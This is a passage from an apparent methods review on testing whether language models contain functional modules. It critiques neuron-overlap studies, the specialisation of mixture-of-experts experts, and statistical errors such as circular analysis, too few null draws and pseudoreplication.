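Kryvosheieva and colleagues then replaced a noun or verb in each grammatical sentence with a word that was grammatically correct but out of place, and selected the units that responded to this change. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. The researchers conclude that the agreement units primarily capture syntax. But 13.3% is only slightly below the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement, and well above the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, so some of the agreement units may respond to unexpected words in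 general.

### GPT-2 and the wording of the prompts

Han and colleagues used two further controls to check whether the overlaps reflect reasoning. In the first, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model that can handle the language tasks but not the others. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time in language, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the three reasoning domains, where random choices would give 25%. It usually gave the same answer to both versions.

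If the tasks or the method had created the pattern, it should also have appeared in GPT-2. Han and colleagues say it did not, but in their supplement they report a weaker, statistically significant version. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across domains (p = 0.0003). The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, compared with at least 0.68 in the large models. Leaving out the language tasks reduced the difference to 0.17 (p = 0.05).

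The ratio is unreliable here. GPT-2's ratio rose to 4.10 without the formal tasks, within the range of the large models (3.5 to 5.9), although GPT-2 cannot do the remaining reasoning tasks.

The pattern could be weaker in GPT-2 for several reasons. The model is hundreds of times smaller than the others and was not trained to follow instructions. Attribution patching measures how a model reacts to the difference between two versions of a reasoning problem, and GPT-2 hardly reacts. The neurons selected for these tasks may therefore be mostly noise, and noisy sets overlap little even if the model has modules. Repeating the selection on two halves of the problems, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did, would show whether GPT-2's sets were reliable enough to compare.

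The second control dealt with the meaning of the prompts. Physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people, so neurons that merely respond to these topics could produce the same domains. Han and colleagues measured the similarity between tasks in four ways and repeated their clustering with each. They also ran a regression to see whether tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after accounting for similarity, and reported the domain effect in standard deviations of overlap.

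| Measure of similarity | Agreement of its clusters with the domains | Domain effect that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Word meanings (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Sentence meanings (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen's own token embeddings | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Neuron overlap recovered the domains with a score of 0.78, and none of the four did nearly as well. The domain effect also remained significant in every regression. This is good evidence that shared vocabulary is not the whole explanation.

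The sentence measure matters most because it comes closest to capturing what a prompt is about. With it, the remaining domain effect was about a third as large as with the other measures. A regression can account for similarity only as well as the measure captures it, so a better measure might reduce the effect further.

The similarity measures also cover only the prompts, not the answers. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, where a neuron may help to write the answer rather than work it out. For example, most of the arithmetic tasks end in a number, so they could share neurons that help to produce numbers. Adding the similarity of the answers to the regression would test this.

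### A smaller study with a different answer

Hanna and colleagues asked a closely related question and found much less separation. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, with five that need reasoning or knowledge, such as tracking objects and naming capital cities. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they found a circuit for each task that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

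The median IoU was 0.15 between two circuits for language form and 0.11 between circuits from different groups. Nearly all the overlaps were significantly higher than chance. Random circuits containing at most 3% of the model's connections, the largest average size in the study, would have an expected IoU of about 0.015 or less. A comparison with random circuits therefore shows that the tasks share parts of the model, but it does not test whether related tasks share more than unrelated ones.

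Every circuit included all of the feedforward blocks. Hanna and colleagues call these shared blocks an "MLP backbone" and removed them to see whether they were hiding a difference. The circuits shrank by half or more, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Running one task's circuit on another task showed more separation between the two groups of tasks. A circuit for a language-form task recovered a median of 11% of the performance on another language-form task, and a circuit for a reasoning or knowledge task recovered 14% on another task in its group. When the two tasks came from different groups, the medians were 1% and 5%. Clustering by these scores put the language-form tasks together. A test that shuffles the group labels would be a useful addition. With five tasks in each group, there are 126 ways to divide them, so the p-value could be as low as 0.008.

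The results of the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A circuit that recovers 85% of performance has to include the general components that every task needs, while the top 0.1% of neurons by attribution can omit most of them. When Han and colleagues increased their sets to 5%, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap across domains, the same as the ratio of 0.15 to 0.11. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differed in model size, training and choice of tasks.

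### When random sets do as well

Other studies have found that units chosen for a skill had no advantage over random ones. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, linked cognitive skills to the datasets that require them, and used pruning to estimate which parts of a model matter for each dataset. They grouped these parts with the Louvain algorithm and found that the groups differed significantly in their mix of skills.

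To test whether this structure was useful, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on datasets for particular skills, updating either the group of parts associated with the skill, a random group of the same size, or the whole model. Updating the associated group changed the weights the most but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over updating the random group. Updating the whole model gave the highest accuracy.

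This result is a good reason not to choose parts for fine-tuning by their skill profile, but it is weaker evidence about where the skills are. Further training can build an ability in parts that did not support it before, so a random selection may catch up even if the original model is specialised. Ablating the same two selections would be a more direct test. The result does show that a significant association between groups and skills may have no practical effect.

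In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the errors of 278 people with aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke. They asked LLaVA 1.6, a model that can process images, to name pictures while they added noise to units in one of its layers. They varied the layer, the share of units and the amount of noise to test 4,000 kinds of damage, with 50 random seeds each. For 79.5% of the people, at least one kind of damage matched the person's results in all seven categories of response.

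Most of these experiments added noise to units drawn at random from the whole layer. As a control, one experiment restricted the noise to the units that a localiser had identified as most involved in naming pictures. The share of people with a good match was 1.08 percentage points lower than with the whole layer, well within the variation between seeds.

The localiser therefore added nothing to the match, but the comparison could easily have missed a real difference between the units. The random sets contained between 10% and 100% of a layer, so they would have included many of the localiser's units. Searching over thousands of settings also gave both methods many chances to find a match. A comparison at one fixed, small amount of damage would be more sensitive. The control is adequate for Yang and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out whether their results depended on the choice of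 units.

### Comparing search methods with one another

A final group of studies looks for modules without choosing the tasks first. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) partitions a model's neurons and a collection of texts together, so that each module consists of some neurons and the texts on which they are most active. It scores a partition by multiplying two numbers. The first, "activation modularity", is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module. The second is high when the modules are of similar size, which prevents the search from producing one huge module and many tiny ones.

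Yu and colleagues' algorithm starts from a simple clustering. It moves each neuron to whichever module gives the highest score, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. They compared it with five other clustering algorithms, including k-means and spectral clustering, on three Qwen models. It had the best score in the two smaller models for every number of modules they tried, from 5 to 20. With 10 modules in the smallest model, it scored 12.0, and the best of the others scored 7.9.

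This comparison shows that the algorithm is good at maximising its own score. The other algorithms were not designed to maximise it, and a method that accepts only the best move at each step cannot finish below its starting point. None of the five is a null baseline, because they all search the same real activations, and one of them would still score highest if those activations had no modules.

Random partitions would be too easy to beat, for the same reason as with the modularity score Q. Yu and colleagues rescale the activations so that each neuron averages zero over all texts, which means a random partition should have an activation modularity near zero. A search can find a partition with a higher score even in noise. Suppose there are 1,000 texts in 10 equal groups and the activations are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. A neuron's average over the 100 texts in a group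 has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the highest of its 10 averages will typically be about 0.15. Assigning every neuron to its best group, without moving any texts, therefore raises the activation modularity from zero to about 0.15.

The reported values for 10 modules are 0.71 and 0.78 in the two smaller models, so noise alone probably doesn't explain them unless the number of texts was small. But activations can also be correlated for uninteresting reasons, such as the length or language of a text. Shuffling each neuron's activations across the texts and rerunning the search would only rule out noise. An untrained copy of the model, given the same texts, would be a more informative baseline.

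## Testing experts in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has a built-in partition whose groups are the experts. For each token, the router scores every expert by taking a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the token, then sends the token to the highest-scoring experts. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them for each token.

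A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts, so there is no search for modules to repeat on every baseline draw. A baseline is still needed because the router sends different tokens to different experts. Experts therefore nearly always differ in the text they process, and the baseline helps tell which of these differences reflect specialisation.

### How experts can differ without specialising

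An expert that has processed only a few tokens will have an unusual mix by chance. Load balancing can also produce differences between experts. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty that spreads them more evenly. Even if two experts are interchangeable, the router still has to divide the tokens between them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove that tokens with similar internal representations must get similar scores from the router. The two experts will therefore tend to receive different kinds of tokens, even if either could have handled them all.

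Load balancing can also reduce specialisation. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models on eight languages with different scripts. When they balanced the load within each sequence of text, the router had to spread a single language over many experts, so the experts were used evenly but specialised less by language. Balancing over more sequences at once reduced this conflict between even use and specialisation. A lack of topic experts may therefore result from how developers balanced the load.

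An expert can appear to specialise in a topic when it only handles tokens that are common in text on that topic. An expert that only closes brackets will receive far more tokens from mathematics papers than from novels, even though it stores no mathematical knowledge.

### The random-expert baseline

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, designed a baseline for the problem of small samples. They grouped the model's vocabulary into k clusters of related tokens. For each expert, P is the share of its tokens in each cluster, and Q is the average of these shares over all experts in the layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

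JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The score is 0 if the expert's mix of tokens matches the layer's average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. To find the baseline for an expert that processed n tokens, Herbst and colleagues draw n tokens at random from Q and calculate the average divergence of such draws. They then subtract this average from the expert's score.

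Suppose the vocabulary has four clusters that are equally common in the layer. Two experts have processed 4 tokens each, and a third has processed 400. Four random tokens can fall into the clusters in 4⁴ = 256 ways, so the baseline for the first two experts can be calculated exactly.

| Expert | Tokens in each cluster | Raw score | Baseline | Corrected score | Random experts scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
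| Rare expert A | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.156 | 0.204 | −0.049 | 91% |
| Rare expert B | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.344 | 0.204 | 0.140 | 20% |
| Busy expert | 160, 80, 80, 80 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.017 | Almost none |

Before the correction, rare expert A scores eight times as high as the busy expert. Afterwards its score is below zero, while the busy expert's score hardly changes. Subtracting an average is not a complete test, however. Rare expert B has the highest corrected score of the three, but a fifth of random experts would score as high. Ranking each expert among its simulated counterparts would give a p-value to report with the corrected score.

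When every cluster contains many tokens, the baseline is approximately (k − 1)/(8n ln 2). Herbst and colleagues analysed a million tokens, so the average OLMoE expert processed about 125,000. With 5,000 equally common clusters, its baseline would be 0.007. An expert that processed 2,500 tokens, too few for the approximation to hold, would have a baseline of about 0.42, above the 0.4 that Herbst and colleagues regard as strong specialisation.

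### What remained after the correction

Herbst and colleagues calculated two versions of the score. Routing specialisation uses the tokens an expert receives, and functional specialisation uses the tokens its output makes more likely to come next. In OLMoE, routing specialisation rose in the early layers and again in the middle ones, while functional specialisation rose sharply in the late layers. The table gives the scores of three experts with 10 and 5,000 clusters.

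| What the expert appears to do | Routing, 10 | Routing, 5,000 | Functional, 10 | Functional, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close brackets in LaTeX formulas | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Complete terms from role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Recognise parts of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

Functional scores in late layers were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude from this that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets, and do not cover broad domains such as biology. But splitting a cluster into smaller ones can never lower the raw divergence, so some increase is expected. The role-playing expert deals with a topic, and its scores rise in the same way as the bracket expert's. The increase is evidence that these experts specialise narrowly, but it does not show whether an expert specialises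 in a topic or an operation.

A language model also described each expert from the passages where the expert contributed most. A second model then used the description to try to identify which 10 of 20 passages the expert was active on. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, where F1 combines the share of picks that are right with the share of active passages found. Picking all 20 passages would have scored 0.67.

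*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested the same description method on passages drawn more widely from each expert's activity, with 15 active passages to every 85 inactive ones. Marking every passage as active then scores only 0.26. For OLMoE, the descriptions scored 0.31, and a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored 0.34. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions scored 0.38 and the list 0.30. *RouterInterp* also graded matches more strictly, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the descriptions probably fit the passages where an expert contributes most and miss much of its other activity.

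Herbst and colleagues also wrote sentences to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. The matching expert was usually among the top 8 contributors to the expected word. OLMoE uses only 8 experts per token, so any chosen expert that makes the word more likely is automatically in the top 8. The result is still informative, because the router would choose a random expert only 12.5% of the time. The control is less informative, because the router left the expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, and it would leave out a random expert 87.5% of the time.

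### The comparison with dense networks

Herbst and colleagues also report that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense networks, which use all their weights for every token. This comparison doesn't use the random-expert baseline. For each of 58 concepts, such as "verb" or "inside a formula", they trained simple classifiers that used 1 to 64 neurons. With a single neuron, classifiers on mixture-of-experts models often had nearly perfect F1 scores, while those on dense models did much worse. The difference was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

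However, the search favours mixture-of-experts models. The researchers kept the best result from any layer of a dense model, but from any expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. They therefore chose from 32 results for OLMo-7B, 1,024 for OLMoE and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each expert's classifier also used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If 90% of those tokens were verbs, answering "verb" every time would give an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron's activation.

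Both effects tend to grow as models have more experts and use a smaller share of them, so they could also contribute to the trend. A suitable baseline would shuffle the concept labels among each expert's tokens and repeat the whole search, keeping the number of candidates and the share of positive examples the same.

Small simulations independently support the trend. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared networks with the same total number of weights and found that those with more experts packed fewer features into each dimension. However, the dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately.

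### Tokens in a document are not independent

The random-expert baseline draws each token independently, but real tokens are grouped in documents. If the busy expert's 400 tokens came from four documents, each with tokens from only one cluster, chance would produce as much divergence as with four independent tokens, and the baseline would be 0.204 instead of 0.001. A less extreme case is an expert that receives 100 tokens from each document, with a correlation of 0.05 between tokens from the same document. The formula used earlier for overlapping sub-functions gives a variance about six times larger than for independent tokens, and the baseline rises by about the same factor.

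Researchers can test whether experts specialise by topic by shuffling topic labels among whole documents while leaving the routing within each document unchanged. Data from Wang and colleagues would suit this test. They compared 100 sequences of web text with 100 sequences of mathematics in five models. Sequences with similar representations used similar experts, and pairs from different collections were less similar than pairs from the same one. Shuffling the two labels among the 200 sequences would show how often chance produces a difference that large.

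Lasy and colleagues measured how often gpt-oss-20b sent tokens from 16 collections, such as GitHub and ArXiv, to each expert. Most experts received tokens from each collection at about the overall rate, but a few received tokens from particular collections much more often. The researchers compared these rates with those expected if each collection had its own dedicated experts. The comparison is good evidence against such a strict division, but only a document shuffle could show whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce.

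A fixed threshold cannot replace this kind of baseline, because the number of experts that would cross it by chance depends on how many tokens and documents each one received. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) counts an expert as specialised in Hebrew or English if its language index is more than 0.1 from zero. By this rule, 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model are specialised, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

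### Separating vocabulary from topic

Even against a baseline that shuffles whole documents, an expert could seem to specialise in medicine only because it handles the words "patient" and "dose". Researchers can test this by shuffling routing decisions among occurrences of the same token. This preserves each expert's load and exact vocabulary but makes routing independent of context. If the expert's preference for medical documents remains, vocabulary is enough to explain it.

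Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, controlled for vocabulary by comparing pairs of sentences that contain the same word, used in either the same sense or different ones. They corrected the number of shared experts for chance:

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Two random sets of k experts out of E share k²/E experts on average. Mixtral-8x7B chooses 2 of 8 experts, so the expected overlap is 0.5 experts. DeepSeek-R1 chooses 8 of 256, so its expected overlap is 0.25. The overlap score corrects for chance by computing (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (k − expected overlap). If two sets share half of their experts, the score is 0.33 in Mixtral and 0.48 in R1.

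In all three models tested, two uses of a word shared fewer experts when the word's sense differed than when it was the same (p < 0.001), and the difference was largest in R1. Routing therefore depends on more than the word itself. However, sentences that use a word in the same sense may share more of their other words, so the result could partly reflect context in general. The researchers acknowledge that R1's larger number of experts may explain its stronger effect.

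Lasy and colleagues measured how well token identity alone predicts routing in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. In one middle layer of each model, predictions based on the current token had F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.30 respectively, compared with about 0.22 in either model for always predicting that an expert would be chosen. Adding the previous token raised the scores to 0.63 and 0.36. Predictions based on sparse autoencoder latents, which can reflect the whole context, reached 0.74 and 0.73. Token identity therefore explains a large part of the routing in OLMoE and a much smaller part in gpt-oss-20b.

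### Random, hash and untrained routers

A hash router assigns every token in the vocabulary to a fixed, randomly chosen expert. The assignment is not learned and does not depend on context, but the experts would still easily pass the random-expert test. If eight experts received equal numbers of tokens and each vocabulary token counted as its own cluster, every expert would have a divergence of 0.72, and subtracting the small-sample baseline would barely change this. The experts would also appear to specialise in certain topics, because topics differ in vocabulary.

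A random linear router assigns tokens to experts by applying untrained weights to each token's internal representation. Using one on a trained model's representations would show how much specialisation arises from an arbitrary linear division of them. Zhang and colleagues instead used an untrained Switch Transformer, in which the representations were random as well.

Researchers can also train models with fixed routers from the start. *SpecDrop* (2026) includes two such controls, one with a frozen hash table and one with a fixed random projection. Olson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random routing performed about as well as learned routing. That would mean a model can perform well without learning where to send its tokens, but its experts might still not be interchangeable, because with a hash router each expert trains only on its own part of the vocabulary.

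### The dispute over what experts specialise in

Some researchers think experts specialise in domains such as biology or computer code, while others think they respond mainly to particular tokens or syntax. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. Lasy and colleagues think each expert handles many unrelated features, because features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering.

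To test this, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 latents that best predicted each expert's use and sorted them into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single topic would have all 20 in one cluster. On average, an expert's latents fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. If latents were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters, the average would be 16.6. The average expert is therefore about a third of the way from random assignment to having a single topic.

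Even that degree of coherence is uncertain, because the figure for random latents assumes clusters of equal size. If five clusters held half of all latents, 20 random latents would fall into only about 13 clusters. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts would give the right comparison.

Wang and colleagues doubt that people can interpret routing patterns at all. They studied solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 models. For each solution, they identified the most-used experts that together processed 80% of the tokens. When different models had answered the same question, these sets had an average intersection over union of about 60%, no higher than when one model had answered different questions. The set of experts used therefore depended about as much on who wrote the solution as on which question it answered. However, all the questions were mathematical,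 so the result is weak evidence about specialisation by domain.

The 60% figure also needs a chance baseline. If a solution used all experts equally, it would take 80% of them to process 80% of the tokens, and two unrelated sets of that size would have an IoU of about 67%. The actual sets may be smaller, which would lower the overlap expected by chance.

These accounts are partly compatible. Wang and colleagues summarise several earlier studies as finding a small group of experts that does most of the processing in every domain, alongside others that are more sensitive to domain. They also found that the first layer of gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts for the word "apple" in everyday and programming contexts, while later layers used fewer of the same experts for both. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) followed tokens through successive layers and found that some paths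 mostly carried punctuation, while others carried names or verbs of speech.

Clear topic experts may require special training. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training produced no clear match between tasks and experts, with or without load balancing. Adding a penalty that encouraged routing by task produced a clear match, with similar accuracy. But human categories are not always the best way to divide inputs among experts. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) reports that an image model had a reconstruction error of 16.6 when human labels determined which of five experts to use, and about 15.7 when a router learned to use seven.

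### Removing experts with equal load

Routing statistics describe only which tokens an expert receives, so testing whether it has a distinct skill requires an intervention. Researchers can remove the expert and compare the damage with the damage from removing other experts in the same layer that process as many tokens. If the claim is that the expert specialises in a topic, the comparison experts should process as many tokens from that topic. Otherwise, removing an expert that processes a fifth of all medical tokens might harm medical answers just because so many tokens depend on it.

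Random removal is a roughly load-matched baseline in gpt-oss-20b because its experts handle nearly equal traffic. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, report that strong balancing gives each of the 32 experts in a layer about 3.1% of the traffic. They removed a quarter of the experts, chosen at random or by one of several measures of importance. Router mass adds up the probabilities that the router gives an expert, REAP also accounts for the size of the expert's output, and MESA protects whichever domain is losing most. The table gives percent accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

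| How experts were chosen for removal | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 88.9 | 76.7 | 64.5 |
| Random | 78.5 | 33.3 | – |
| Lowest router mass | 83.2 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| Lowest REAP score | 89.3 | 73.3 | 47.7 |
| MESA | 92.9 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

The choice of which experts to keep clearly mattered, even though the load was nearly even across experts. But REAP is designed to keep experts with large outputs, so it may have done better than random removal in mathematics partly because it left more activity. Comparing REAP's selection with random sets of experts matched on output size would test this.

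Models pruned with MESA did clearly better at science than models pruned with REAP. The REAP models did better at competition mathematics, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the apparent double dissociation is not clearly established. Each method removed 192 experts at once, so the results cannot show what any single expert does.

The choice of test statistic could have reversed the conclusion. Removing random experts improved perplexity on Wikipedia text from 126 to 41, while removing experts with REAP worsened it to 145. Random removal would have looked best by perplexity alone, although it reduced the model's performance on mathematics the most.

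Another test keeps every expert but sends a token to different ones, so the amount of computation stays constant. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on four models, including OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. When a model was confident about the next token, the router's choices agreed well with which experts gave the best predictions. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, the router's choices were uninformative, and other sets of experts consistently predicted the token better. For those tokens, being chosen by the router is poor evidence that an expert is the right one.

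## Errors that let an arbitrary division pass

An arbitrary division can pass a test even with a suitable baseline, because of how researchers select the groups, count the evidence or choose what to report. Many of the best-documented cases come from neuroscience and genetics, where researchers also search through thousands of measurements.

### Choosing and testing groups with the same data

An analysis is circular when researchers use the same data to choose the groups and to test them. Noise in the data then affects which group each neuron goes into, so the groups differ in that noise even if nothing else separates them.

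Suppose ten neurons respond equally to all topics on average. A researcher measures each neuron's average activation on mathematics minus its average on novels, and the differences are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher puts the five highest neurons in group A and the five lowest in group B, then measures all ten again on new texts.

| Texts | Group A | Group B | Averages | Difference |
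|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1.5, 1.0, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.4, −0.7, −1.0, −1.5 | 0.74 and −0.74 | 1.48 |
| Second set | −0.3, 1.2, −0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.8, −1.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.6 | 0.14 and 0.08 | 0.06 |

On the first set, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.0025. Shuffling the group memberships doesn't correct the error. There are 252 ways to choose five neurons for group A, and the researcher has already picked the one with the largest difference, so p is 1/252, or about 0.004. Shuffling would give the same p-value for any ten different numbers. The error is worse in larger networks, where t rises from 4.3 with ten neurons to typically about 13 with a hundred. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes the same effect when clustering splits observations from a single normal distribution into two groups.

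On the second set, the difference almost disappears (p = 0.91). If the researcher had fine-tuned the network between the two measurements, fine-tuning would appear to have lowered group A's preference for mathematics and raised group B's. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) gives a similar example, in which researchers split biological neurons by their initial activity and then find that the quiet ones have become more active.

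Circularity is harder to notice when only one step reuses the data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, tried to decode from brain scans what kind of object a person was looking at and which of two judgements the person was making about it. They trained the decoder on half of the scans and tested it on the other half, but used all the scans to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue). The decoder was over 90% accurate at both tasks, and did just as well when random numbers replaced the scans.

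Selecting voxels without using the test scans reduced accuracy on random numbers to the 50% expected from guessing. On the real scans, the decoder still classified the kind of object correctly about 75% of the time, but it could no longer identify which judgement the person was making. Choosing neurons with all the prompts before setting some aside for testing would be the same mistake as using the test scans to select voxels.

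The error can also distort results about a region that really is active. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region respond equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. They located the region with a properly corrected test comparing A with D. It then seemed to respond significantly more to A than to B in 20 of 100 runs, when 5 would be expected by chance. They also checked 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them, though they do not think all of these papers' main claims were wrong.

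The simplest remedy is to choose the groups with one set of inputs and test them with another. Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently by rotating which part serves as the test set, but researchers have to choose the groups again for each test set.

In the example, the researcher holds out texts and keeps every neuron in its group. Holding out neurons instead would not work, because the neurons are the observations being clustered. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows this problem with random observations. Gao, Bien and Witten clustered half of them, assigned each of the others to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested only those others. The test still gave far too many false positives, because each observation's own values had decided its group.

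Testing on held-out texts also cannot show that the neurons form distinct groups. If neurons differ reliably in how much more strongly they respond to mathematics than to other text, the top half will differ from the bottom half on any texts, even if the values form a continuum with no gap between the halves. An untrained network could pass this test too.

### Repeating the search in every baseline draw

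Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest asking how often noise alone would produce an effect at least as strong if researchers "searched for an effect the way we did". In the example, this means repeatedly drawing ten new random numbers, splitting them into the highest five and the lowest five, and recording the difference between the two groups. The average difference is about 1.48, so the original result is typical of noise and p is about 0.5.

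The search for a division includes every choice that could raise its score. If researchers run k-means from 100 starting points on the real network but from only one on each shuffled network, the real network has an unfair advantage. It also has one if they discard networks with odd results, or pick the number of groups that looks best, without doing the same for the shuffled networks. Rules for keeping only the top-scoring items are part of the search too. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes language models, examines whether its results depend on such rules, including one that keeps the 10,000 strongest connections.

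Repeating the search tests whether the network as a whole has more structure than the baseline. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) points out that this differs from testing whether two particular clusters are distinct. A network with one real module and eleven arbitrary groups might easily score higher than its shuffled versions.

### A p-value corrected for the clustering

Selective inference tests particular clusters without needing new data. Gao and colleagues calculate how often two clusters would be at least as far apart as the observed ones, counting only data from which the algorithm would have returned those same clusters. To make this calculation manageable, they keep everything fixed except the distance between the two clusters:

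1. Measure the distance between the clusters' averages.
2. Slide the clusters together and apart, and find the distances at which the algorithm still returns them.
3. Assuming no real difference, divide the probability of a distance in that range at least as large as the observed one by the probability of any distance in the range.

In the ten-neuron example, the lowest neuron in group A is 0.2 above the highest in group B. The groups can therefore slide together by 0.2 before they overlap, so the algorithm returns them at any distance above 1.28. For two groups of five chosen in advance, the difference between averages would have a standard deviation of √(2/5), or 0.63. The probability of a distance of at least 1.48 is then 0.0193, and the probability of at least 1.28 is 0.0430. The corrected p-value is

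p = 0.0193 / 0.0430 = 0.45

Gao and colleagues tested the method on gene activity in 600 immune cells that were all of one type. Clustering split the cells into three groups, and an ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups. The method's corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For cells of three different types, the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the method can detect real clusters.

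A test that corrects for how the clusters were chosen can also miss real differences between them. In measurements of penguins, three pairs of clusters containing different species had corrected p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71, although the clusters looked far apart. This happens when the observed distance between clusters is close to the smallest distance at which the algorithm would return the same clusters. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* reports that adding randomness to the clustering makes the test considerably more powerful. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to testing one measurement at a time, for hierarchical and k-means clustering.

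The calculation assumes that the noise is normally distributed with a known spread and that the observations are independent. Neurons in a trained network are correlated, so researchers who cluster neurons cannot use the calculation as it stands. Repeating the search on baseline networks requires fewer assumptions, but it does not test individual clusters.

### Too few draws

With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is low enough for a single test at the 0.05 level. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 20, to 0.0025, so no group can pass even if it beats every shuffle. For m tests, researchers need at least m/0.05 − 1 shuffles.

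| Number of tests | Threshold for each test | Fewest draws that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 399 |
| 80 | 0.000625 | 1,599 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 19,999 |

With the minimum number of draws, a group fails if even one baseline score is as high as the real one. Suppose 0.2% of all possible baseline scores are that high, which is low enough to meet the threshold for 20 tests. With 399 draws, the group will pass just 45% of the time. With 3,999 draws, it can have up to nine such scores and still pass, so it will pass about 72% of the time.

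A test with too few null draws usually misses real modules. But it lets arbitrary groups pass when researchers respond by skipping the correction for multiple comparisons, or by reporting p as zero, a mistake Phipson and Smyth warn against.

Relying on a single random set is another error, because an unusual set can make the real group look special. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared important attention heads with one random set of heads, then checked the comparison with eight more. In OLMo 1B, the new results all lay within about one percentage point of each other, with the original in the middle. In Pythia 1B, the first random set had a surprisingly large effect, but the effect varied greatly between draws. The study recommends at least five draws when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction, though five give only a rough idea of the spread.

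More draws often take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that shuffling labels or rotating a layer's activations requires no retraining, and that researchers can reuse stored activations. If every draw requires training a network, researchers may have to use only a few draws and test fewer groups.

### Thousands of neurons in one network

Neurons in the same network share its starting weights, training data and training run, so treating them as independent evidence is pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found this error in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%. A typical sign is a tiny p-value from a test whose sample size is the number of neurons, prompts or tokens.

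A thousand neurons with an average correlation of 0.05 count as only about 20 independent ones under the variance formula used earlier for overlapping sub-functions, and adding more such neurons cannot raise this above 20.

A permutation test on one network can support a claim about the groups in that network, but a claim about what training generally produces needs several independently trained networks. Running k-means with 100 random seeds on one network shows how stable the clustering is, not whether other training runs would produce similar groups.

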